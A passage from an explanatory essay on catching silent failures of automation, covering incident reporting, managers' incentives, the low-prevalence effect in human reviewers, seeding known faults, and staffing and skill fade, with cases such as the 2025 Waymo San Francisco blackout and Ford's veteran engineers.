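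These laws mostly concern incidents that have already done serious harm, and they require the company to report to a government body that may then act against it. They help ensure that victims and regulators find out, but they will produce few reports of near misses, since a company gains nothing by volunteering one. AI has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation, which would require a body with no power to punish that takes near-miss reports from individual engineers and customers as well as companies and sends warnings to the whole industry. Setting one up would be harder than it was for aviation in 1976, because an AI developer's near miss may reveal how its product works, whereas pilots from rival airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports.

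### Targets, budgets and bonuses

Most offices can change their own incentives sooner than lawmakers can. They should first replace any target for the share of cases automated, because it rewards silent failures. A better target is the money that automation saves minus the estimated cost of its failures, including customers' losses. By that measure, the manager who closed 500 more claims by lowering the confidence threshold, 400 of them wrongly, would have saved £2,500 at £5 a claim and lost £400,000 at about £1,000 a failure. A manager could still inflate the figure by persuading auditors to class wrong refusals as matters of judgement, or by arguing for a lower cost per failure. The auditors should therefore report to someone else, and the office should set the cost per failure before the year begins.

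Organisations tend to cut budgets for finding failures when things go well. A member of the Du Pont team predicted that once problems fell, managers would take people away and the problems would return, and company-wide cuts did weaken the programme. In the successful cases that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often reserved the freed resources for further improvement. An insurer could do the same with a fixed part of its savings from automation. The larger insurer saves £4.95 million a year, and auditing 30,000 claims at £2 each costs £60,000, a little over 1 percent of that. Managers can game a protected budget by charging existing work to it, so the office should specify what the money must buy, such as a set number of independent checks, and publish whether this was delivered.

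Bonuses are the hardest incentive to get right. At a National Academies workshop, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. The measure used to set a bonus may also miss the most serious accidents. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded, and told shareholders that by its own measures 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After a public outcry, executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

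Paying managers according to the failures that an independent audit finds would solve the reporting problem but would mostly reward luck. If the insurer's true failure rate stays at 0.1 percent and auditors check 3,000 claims a year, they will find three failures on average. They will find one or none in one year out of five, and five or more nearly as often. The manager would gain or lose a bonus without having changed anything.

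It is safer to pay managers for work they control, such as completing audits on time, repairing known faults and answering every report. They can still meet these targets with hurried audits and empty replies, so someone independent has to check a sample of the work. The Post Office's executive bonus for 2021–22, for example, partly rewarded support for the Horizon inquiry. The Post Office's annual report wrongly stated that the inquiry's chair, Williams, had confirmed the executives' performance, and the company apologised in 2023.

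A bonus based on the reporting share is harder to game, because staff would have to know which claims the auditors will pick. The office should therefore draw the audit sample only after the reporting deadline. Paying for each report will produce many reports of trivial errors, such as spelling mistakes. For senior managers, the office can hold back part of the bonus for three or four years and reduce it if auditors later find serious failures from their time in charge. This discourages managers from leaving problems for a successor, but it also gives them a reason to hope that nobody finds any. They should therefore lose much less for a failure they disclosed than for one somebody else discovered.

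## Keeping reviewers alert when failures are rare

A bonus or a protected budget gives people a reason to look for failures, but they may still miss them. Many organisations have a person check an automated system's decisions before they take effect. If the system is good, nearly all the decisions that person checks are correct, and people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

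### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Psychologists describe a searcher's performance with three measures. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The *decision criterion*, c, is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. The *quitting threshold* is how long the person searches before answering that nothing is there. Researchers calculate sensitivity and criterion from H, the share of targets the person reports, and F, the share of harmless cases the person wrongly reports:

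d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Then d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag claims, c might rise to 0.76 while d′ stays the same. The reviewer would then wrongly flag only 2 percent of sound claims but miss 30 percent of faulty ones, three times as many as before.

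Rarity seems to act mainly on the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "absent". Sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size, which may be smaller than 1.80 because small studies reported the largest shifts and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying effects.

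People also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an experiment in which the frequency of targets rose and fell in waves over 1,000 searches. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with target frequency, but sensitivity did not.

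Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe's group later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. Each examined five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and still did better in the fifth than in the first three. Everyone saw the sets in the same order, so practice may explain part of the later improvement.

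In a 2013 study that was closer to real work, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 old mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent when they read the same images in a session where half had cancer. The researchers estimated that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because cancers are rare, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

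Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation. Sixty people each made 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 percent of the searches. After one in four searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Those who had been were more likely to miss a target, and in most comparisons between statistical models, mind wandering explained the misses well enough without any direct effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still expect rarity to have some direct effect, since the margins between the models were small.

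In their data, people in the 10 percent group reported clearly more mind wandering only after searches that contained a target. This is puzzling because targets appeared at random, so if rarity makes minds wander, it should have done so whether or not a search contained one. Perhaps finding a target brought people's attention back, or people who suspected a miss blamed it on daydreaming. If wandering is the main cause of misses, shorter spells of reviewing should help more than reminders to be careful.

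Most of this research concerns visual search, but people who check claims mostly make judgements, which can drift the other way. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that as blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Caruso and colleagues explain that this tends to happen when people get no feedback. A reviewer who rarely meets a wrong refusal might therefore start flagging harmless oddities. An office can't tell which way its reviewers have drifted unless it tests them on cases where it knows the answer.

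### How automation weakens the check behind it

When a system removes most faults, reviewers see faults less often. For example, suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 contain a fault such as an altered invoice. If software finds and removes 950 of the faulty claims, reviewers are left with 99,050 claims, of which 50 are faulty. The share of faulty claims they see falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

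If reviewers miss 10 percent of the 50 remaining faults, 5 get through, and if they miss 30 percent, 15 do. Either result is far better than people could manage alone, since reviewers who missed 10 percent of the original 1,000 faults would let 100 through. But if 15 get through, an insurer that planned for 5 would have three times as many failures to cover.

More than 15 faults could get through, because few laboratory studies have used targets this rare. The best-known exception is Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which analysed results from a smartphone game in which players search luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If the insurer's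 reviewers missed faults as often as players missed the rarest items, about 37 of the 50 faults would get through.

These were players of a game, and the frequencies were for individual items rather than for all threats together. But an insurer's 50 faults are also of many kinds, each rarer than the total. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection falls by about the same amount each time an item's frequency halves. Caruso and colleagues instead found a roughly straight-line relationship, which would make detection at 0.05 percent little worse than at 2 percent, but most of their data came from targets at 2 to 5 percent. Apart from their rarity, the 50 faults may also be harder for people to find because they are the ones the software missed.

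A reviewer who grows reluctant to flag claims is not necessarily being careless. To make the fewest mistakes, the reviewer should flag a claim only if the evidence is (1 − p)/p times likelier to come from a faulty claim than from a sound one, where p is the share of claims with faults. For this insurer that ratio is 99,000 to 50, or 1,980. But mistakes do not all cost the same, so the ratio should be

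(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a second look after a false alarm costs £2 and a missed fault costs £3,000, the ratio falls from 1,980 to 1.3. The reviewer should then flag a claim when the evidence even slightly favours a fault.

With the sensitivity in the earlier example, cutting misses from 30 percent to 10 percent would catch 10 more faults but add about 7,850 false alarms, which would cost £15,700. At £3,000 a fault, the extra catches are worth £30,000 and the change is worthwhile. At £1,000 a fault, it isn't. Someone should work this out and tell the reviewers, because they hear about false alarms from irritated colleagues and may never hear about a miss. Incentives can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had the stronger effect.

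### Trusting a system that is usually right

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant because it has worked well so far. It often occurs alongside the low-prevalence effect, but it is about trust in the machine and is strongest when people have other work to do.

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that instructions alone do not prevent it.

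Loss of alertness affects office work too. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Handing a case back to a person doesn't guarantee a careful answer either. For example, a Waymo remote assistant misjudged a school bus.

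Newer systems often mark the suspicious part of an image or document. These marks should counter the low-prevalence effect, because targets are much more common in marked places than elsewhere. In laboratory studies of mammograms, Melina Kunar and colleagues found that correct marks help, but that people are more likely to miss a cancer when the software fails to mark it than when they have no software.

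Kunar (2022) replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. People still relied on it too much, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as a warning, rather than on every image to indicate whether a cancer was present. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) then tested the common advice to tell users how accurate an AI system is. Across seven simulated screening tasks, people who knew the accuracy raised more false alarms and were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

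Radiologists also make more mistakes when an automated suggestion is wrong. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

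Yet AI can improve the whole process even if people trust it too much. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read most of the images and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. The follow-up counted cancers discovered between screenings, which is a good test for silent failures because it doesn't depend on the readers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so there was no sign that the extra detections came with more misses.

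In MASAI, the software sent suspicious cases to more readers and a person still looked at every image, whereas the insurer's software removes the suspicious cases and leaves people with the rest. An insurer could also use its software to rank the remaining claims and give the top few percent to its best reviewers. As with auditors, it should hide the system's answer from reviewers on a sample of claims until they have decided. If they agree with the system much more often when they see its answer first, they are probably following it.

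### Adding known targets

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. This was a short burst of searches in which targets were common and people learned after each search whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

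Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether scattering known targets through the work would help as much as a single burst of extra searches. In their first experiment, 102 students each did 250 searches for a T among Ls, and the T was present in 10 percent of them. In another block, they did 50 extra searches as well. Half the students had these in one burst, and the others had them scattered throughout as "probes", each containing a target. After each extra search, the screen showed where the target was, if there was one. Students found more of the ordinary targets with either method, and neither was clearly better.

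The second experiment tested whether probes containing one target also help people find a different one. In it, 160 students searched for a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it outside the probes. When all the probes contained the same letter, the students did not improve at finding the other.

Eye tracking in the third experiment, with 32 students, suggested why. Probes raised the share of targets found from 68 to 76 percent, but students did not inspect more items before giving up. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. A reviewer who keeps meeting altered invoices in tests may learn to look at invoices first, which would not help them catch a case where the claimant died before payment.

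The fourth experiment bears on why probes with feedback reduce the low-prevalence effect, even though Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search makes it worse, by about 0.97 standard deviations of criterion. People probably learn from the feedback what to expect. When targets are rare, feedback after every search nearly always confirms that nothing was there. In Becker's experiments, people received feedback only on the probes, so every message was about a target.

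To separate the two influences, Becker and colleagues gave 81 students probes with or without feedback. Detection of the more frequently probed letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent overall, and it rose even in the group without feedback, so the probes seem to work mainly by making targets appear more common. The feedback group found more targets (75 percent against 68), but this difference did not depend reliably on whether a block contained probes, so it may partly reflect a difference between the groups. There is still a good argument for feedback, because students without it missed about 30 percent of the probes, and probes they didn't notice could not change how common they expected targets to be.

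It is less clear whether probes make people better at telling targets from non-targets or only more willing to report them. False alarms did not rise in Becker's experiments, but the letters were so easy to distinguish that participants made hardly any. The false alarms that Wolfe's group saw are a better warning of what to expect in harder work.

### Threat image projection

Airports have used known targets for decades, through *threat image projection*. While a screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen shows at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software also records projections that the screener misses.

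Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The software added a threat to 2.9 percent of bags. They wanted to know how many projections a screener must see before the score means much. They measured this by *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

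k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The formula fitted the airport's data well and gave these averages:

| Reliability | Projections per screener | Bags examined at 2.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 16,600 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. By the last six months of the study, a screener had to see 324 projections for the score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and more than four fifths of screeners had not seen that many. Scores had risen above 90 percent on average, so they did little to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport was replacing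 only about a tenth of them each year.

Projection scores partly predict how well screeners find real threats. In 1,184 covert tests, people hired by the airport tried to carry weapons or mock bombs through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found projected threats more often than real objects, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real bombs.

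Part of the gap may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections and judged 34 percent of them unrealistic. They judged 8 percent unrealistic when the threat was inside a bag, but 65 percent when it was on loose items in a tray, where a bomb might lie in plain view across a jacket. If projections look odd, screeners may learn to look for that oddness instead of for weapons.

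The airport's data cannot show whether projections help screeners find more real threats, because every screener saw projections. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports without it, but the airports may have differed in other ways. A high projection score can also coexist with poor results. Claims Journal (2016) mentions an audit in which US screeners missed banned objects in 67 of 70 tests, although US airports had used threat projection for years. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, so the X-ray operators were not responsible for every miss.

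### Seeding an office's work

The insurer whose reviewers read 99,050 claims can copy the airports by adding claims with deliberate faults. Adding 3 percent would mean about 3,000 extra claims a year, costing £6,000 at £2 a review. Reviewers would then see a faulty claim about once in 33 instead of once in 2,000. This would cover its cost if it led them to catch two more real faults a year, worth £3,000 each.

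Nobody knows whether 3 percent is enough to change what reviewers expect. In Becker's experiments, probes made up a sixth to a quarter of all searches. To reach a sixth, the insurer would need almost 20,000 seeded claims at a cost of £40,000, more than the £30,000 it would save if misses fell from 30 to 10 percent. Short bursts would cost less to test. Reviewers could begin each Monday with twenty claims, half of them faulty, and see the answer after each. The airport screeners' improvement carried over to the next set of bags, but no one has established whether it would last through the week.

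The seeds are useful for measurement. With 250 a month, an insurer whose reviewers miss 20 percent of them can estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. If ten reviewers share the work, each will see about 150 seeds in six months. By the airport's figures, each reviewer's score would then have a reliability of about 0.74, which is enough to suggest who might need help but not to discipline anyone. In a team of four handlers who each settle 40 claims a week, each would see only about 30 seeds in six months, so the team should look only at its combined score.

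The best seeds are real failures found by the random audit, with names and other personal details changed. The insurer should choose the mix according to how much harm each kind of failure does rather than how often it occurs. To check that the seeds are realistic, a manager can mix 50 of them with 50 real claims containing similar faults and ask experienced staff to pick out the seeds. If staff classify many more than half of the 100 correctly, some detail distinguishes the seeds from real claims, perhaps a missing postmark or a policy number in the wrong range. Staff should also retire seeds that everyone catches.

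Seeding mostly helps reviewers catch faults that resemble the seeds, so the variety of seeds matters more than their number. The insurer should add several new kinds of fault every month and score each kind separately the first time it appears. Those first-time scores are the best available guide to how reviewers would handle a failure that nobody has listed. They will usually be lower than the overall score, which managers will prefer to quote.

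A seeded claim must never lead to a payment, a refusal letter or a fraud report. Reviewers should not be able to see which claims are seeds, so a separate system has to hold the list and intercept each seed after the reviewer's decision and before anything is sent out. Seeding complete invented claims is safer than adding a fault to a real one, which would delay a real customer. Invented claimants need telephone numbers that reach the team running the test, because a good reviewer may ring them. Someone should count the seeds in and out every day and stop the programme if the numbers don't match. The ordinary statistics must also exclude the seeds, or the year's results will include 3,000 invented claims.

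As soon as reviewers decide a seeded claim, the insurer should point out the fault to them, whether or not they caught it. It should also tell them about real faults that auditors or customers find later. It should not confirm every correct approval, because that would teach reviewers that faults hardly exist. A weekly summary may reasonably replace immediate feedback, but the evidence is limited, since Caruso and colleagues found only one publication testing feedback of this kind.

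The insurer also needs to track false alarms. If reviewers catch more seeds but also flag twice as many sound claims, they have probably become more willing to flag claims rather than better at spotting faults. That may still be worth the money.

An alternative to seeding is to add a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. But a second look at all 99,050 claims would cost about £198,000, and even if it caught all 15 faults that the first reviewer missed, it would save only £45,000. A second reviewer makes more sense for refusals, or for the few claims where a mistake would do the most damage.

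Neither method does much for faults that no one has imagined, and ordinary training has the same weakness. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 volunteers who learned to spot knives in luggage but lost the improvement when the knives changed size. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* taught novices to recognise 14 kinds of harmless object instead of any particular threat, and they could then search simulated bags effectively by looking for whatever did not belong. An insurer could likewise make sure that its reviewers know ordinary claims well, though this gets harder as automation leaves them fewer to handle and their skills fade.

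## Keeping the skills and staff to handle what automation hands back

Reviewers who can recognise a bad claim also need time to read it. An organisation that automates a task has to decide how many people to keep for the cases the system hands back, and the usual calculation gives too low a number.

### Sizing a team by average volume

Suppose an office with forty claims handlers automates 90 percent of its claims. If the remaining claims take three times as long as the old average, because the system handles the easy ones, the office needs twelve handlers rather than the four it would keep if it counted only the number of claims. Even twelve will sometimes be too few, because a storm or a faulty update can make hundreds of claims difficult on the same day. The office can't fill the gap quickly, since new recruits don't know how to handle difficult cases such as settling a dead claimant's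 estate.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a staffing error in 2025 that probably resembles this one. In July it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because an AI voice bot was answering customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* puts the claimed reduction at about 2,000 calls a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* disputes that reduction, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and told Information Age that it had not "adequately" considered "all relevant business considerations".

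The bank has admitted an error, and the union says managers admitted underestimating how long a rise in calls would last. The bank did not say that the remaining calls were longer or harder, though that is a natural inference because a spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) described the bot as "automating simple queries". The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls also looks odd. Forty-five full-time staff work about 1,700 hours a week, so the reduction would free that much time only if each call took about 50 minutes. The bank may also have relied on other forecasts.

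Ford's mistake had more to do with the experience of its staff than with their number. It had come to depend on automated quality systems, and in 2025 it set a record for the most recalls in one year. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product (SupplyChainBrain, *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*). Over three years, Ford took on 350 veterans to train younger staff, correct the AI tools and look for weaknesses in new designs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). The 350 include people promoted from within, according to Ford's statement in Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, although headlines described a mass rehiring. Ford also kept its AI inspection, which uses more than 1,000 cameras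 in 33 plants.

In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier. The veteran engineers may have helped, but Ford (2026) lists many other changes. The company merged departments, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, brought in suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, and Ford attributes it to software. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America, although recalls mostly concern older designs. According to The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See*, it will probably take another couple of years to know whether the engineers fixed the problem.

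The veterans in Ford's programme have no daily production targets, so a busy week does not give their managers a reason to cancel the design reviews. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap starts with that kind of cancellation, so this feature of the programme is worth copying whatever the survey proves.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they had worked in smaller outages.

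The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, says that they had no notable trouble with the lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The city describes the same hours in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

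| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it to let other crews in |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge |
| 5.14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.32 pm | Dispatchers send crews to a second fire and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area; a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
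| 5.53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, although Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

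Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The company had six months' warning about the hotline. SFMTA adds that it had already failed on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper told a city hearing on 2 March 2026, "Absolutely we did not perform well". Cooper said Waymo had not paused at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A colleague said the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff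 to respond faster.

Koopman told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The evidence mostly supports him. The cars roughly followed Bainbridge's recommendation to recognise a doubtful case and hand it to a person, but there were too few people to handle these cases. The reports that came in after 5.55 pm also support an earlier suspension, because cars remain on the streets after a company stops taking bookings.

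But the cars' behaviour contributed too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that a car should have a safe way to wait for help. One that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as fully self-driving. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while another is still blocking it. He also points out that a blackout could take down the mobile network, and then no number of assistants would help.

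Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. These changes address the right problem, but the filing reports no test of them under a similar load. San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman goes further, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

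### How a backlog forms

A comfortable staffing level can quickly become far too low, as an invented example shows. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles normally sends 100 requests an hour, and each takes one minute to answer. This work occupies fewer than two of the company's 20 assistants, so the company appears to have plenty to spare.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each vehicle needs help six times an hour. The fleet now makes 6,000 requests an hour, which would take 100 people to handle. The 20 assistants can clear only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 4,800 an hour.

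The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a vehicle waiting for an answer sends no further requests. Twenty assistants can handle the requests from 200 moving vehicles (200 × 6 = 1,200 an hour), so the number of moving vehicles falls towards 200 and the other 800 stand still. About half the fleet has stopped after ten minutes. Once the queue settles, each vehicle waits 800/1,200 of an hour, or 40 minutes, for every answer.

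This company has one assistant for every 50 vehicles. The real figure for Waymo in February 2026 was about one for every 43, since Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000. The example does not reproduce the night of the blackout, when most of Waymo's fleet was in other cities or other parts of San Francisco. But it can be used to compare remedies:

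| Response | Vehicles stopped at any moment |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| Double the assistants to 40 | 600 |
| Raise the assistants to 100 | About 90, for a minute each |
| Cut requests to one an hour per vehicle | About 20, for a minute each |
| Withdraw 800 vehicles | About 20, for a minute each |
| Have waiting vehicles pull over | 800, but out of the traffic |

Bringing in extra staff is probably the least practical remedy. The company would have to find 80 trained people within about ten minutes, and doubling the team would still leave 600 vehicles stopped. This remedy works better in an insurance office, where a surge lasts for weeks and a former handler can come back from another department.

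Cutting the number of requests works immediately and costs little, but somebody introduced those checks for a reason. If a vehicle proceeds without checking with an assistant, a case that would have been handed back may become a failure that nobody notices. Before cutting requests, the company should therefore find out, in simulation and with staff in the cars, how often the assistants' answers prevented a mistake.

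Pulling over is the only remedy in the table that still works when vehicles can't reach anyone. But 800 vehicles need 800 places to stop, and any vehicle already in an intersection has to clear it first. Withdrawing vehicles early reduces both problems. It has to begin before the queue forms, because a withdrawn vehicle must still finish its trip and drive home past the same dark traffic lights. This company could begin at 300 requests an hour, three times the normal load but only a quarter of what its assistants can handle. It would sometimes withdraw vehicles unnecessarily and leave people waiting for a ride during a blackout, which is a real harm but a smaller one than delaying an ambulance.

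### How skills fade without use

Having enough people will not help if they can no longer do the work. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, and there is now some direct evidence for it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews that evidence.

The closest measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational, so the fall may not reflect a loss of skill. The patients may have differed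 between the two periods, or the doctors may have made less effort when the AI was off.

Pilots' mental skills may fade faster than their physical ones when automation does much of the flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and noticing that an instrument had failed. An earlier review of many experiments also found that mental skills decay faster than physical ones. This is a concern for offices, where almost all the work is mental.

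Recent practice seems to matter more than total experience. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. An insurer therefore can't assume that a handler with twenty years' service is ready if they spent the last ten watching the system.

Aviation has responded in three ways. The first is to have pilots fly manually more often in ordinary service. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to do this. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually, so nobody could tell whether the advice had worked.

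Airlines also use simulators to train pilots for failures that most will never meet. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The co-pilots had not trained for unreliable speed readings or manual flying at high altitude. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators for stalls and unreliable speed readings. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how many the training has prevented.

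Practice can also become too predictable. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. In a 2018 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise varied control problems that came without warning, while ten others practised a predictable series. The first group coped better with a new problem afterwards. Twenty pilots are a small sample to generalise from, but varying a drill takes almost no extra effort.

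Nuclear regulation goes further by setting a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies. Gan and Gan fairly criticise rules like these for counting hours and testing at fixed intervals without specifying how much skill an organisation needs to cope until help arrives.

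### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

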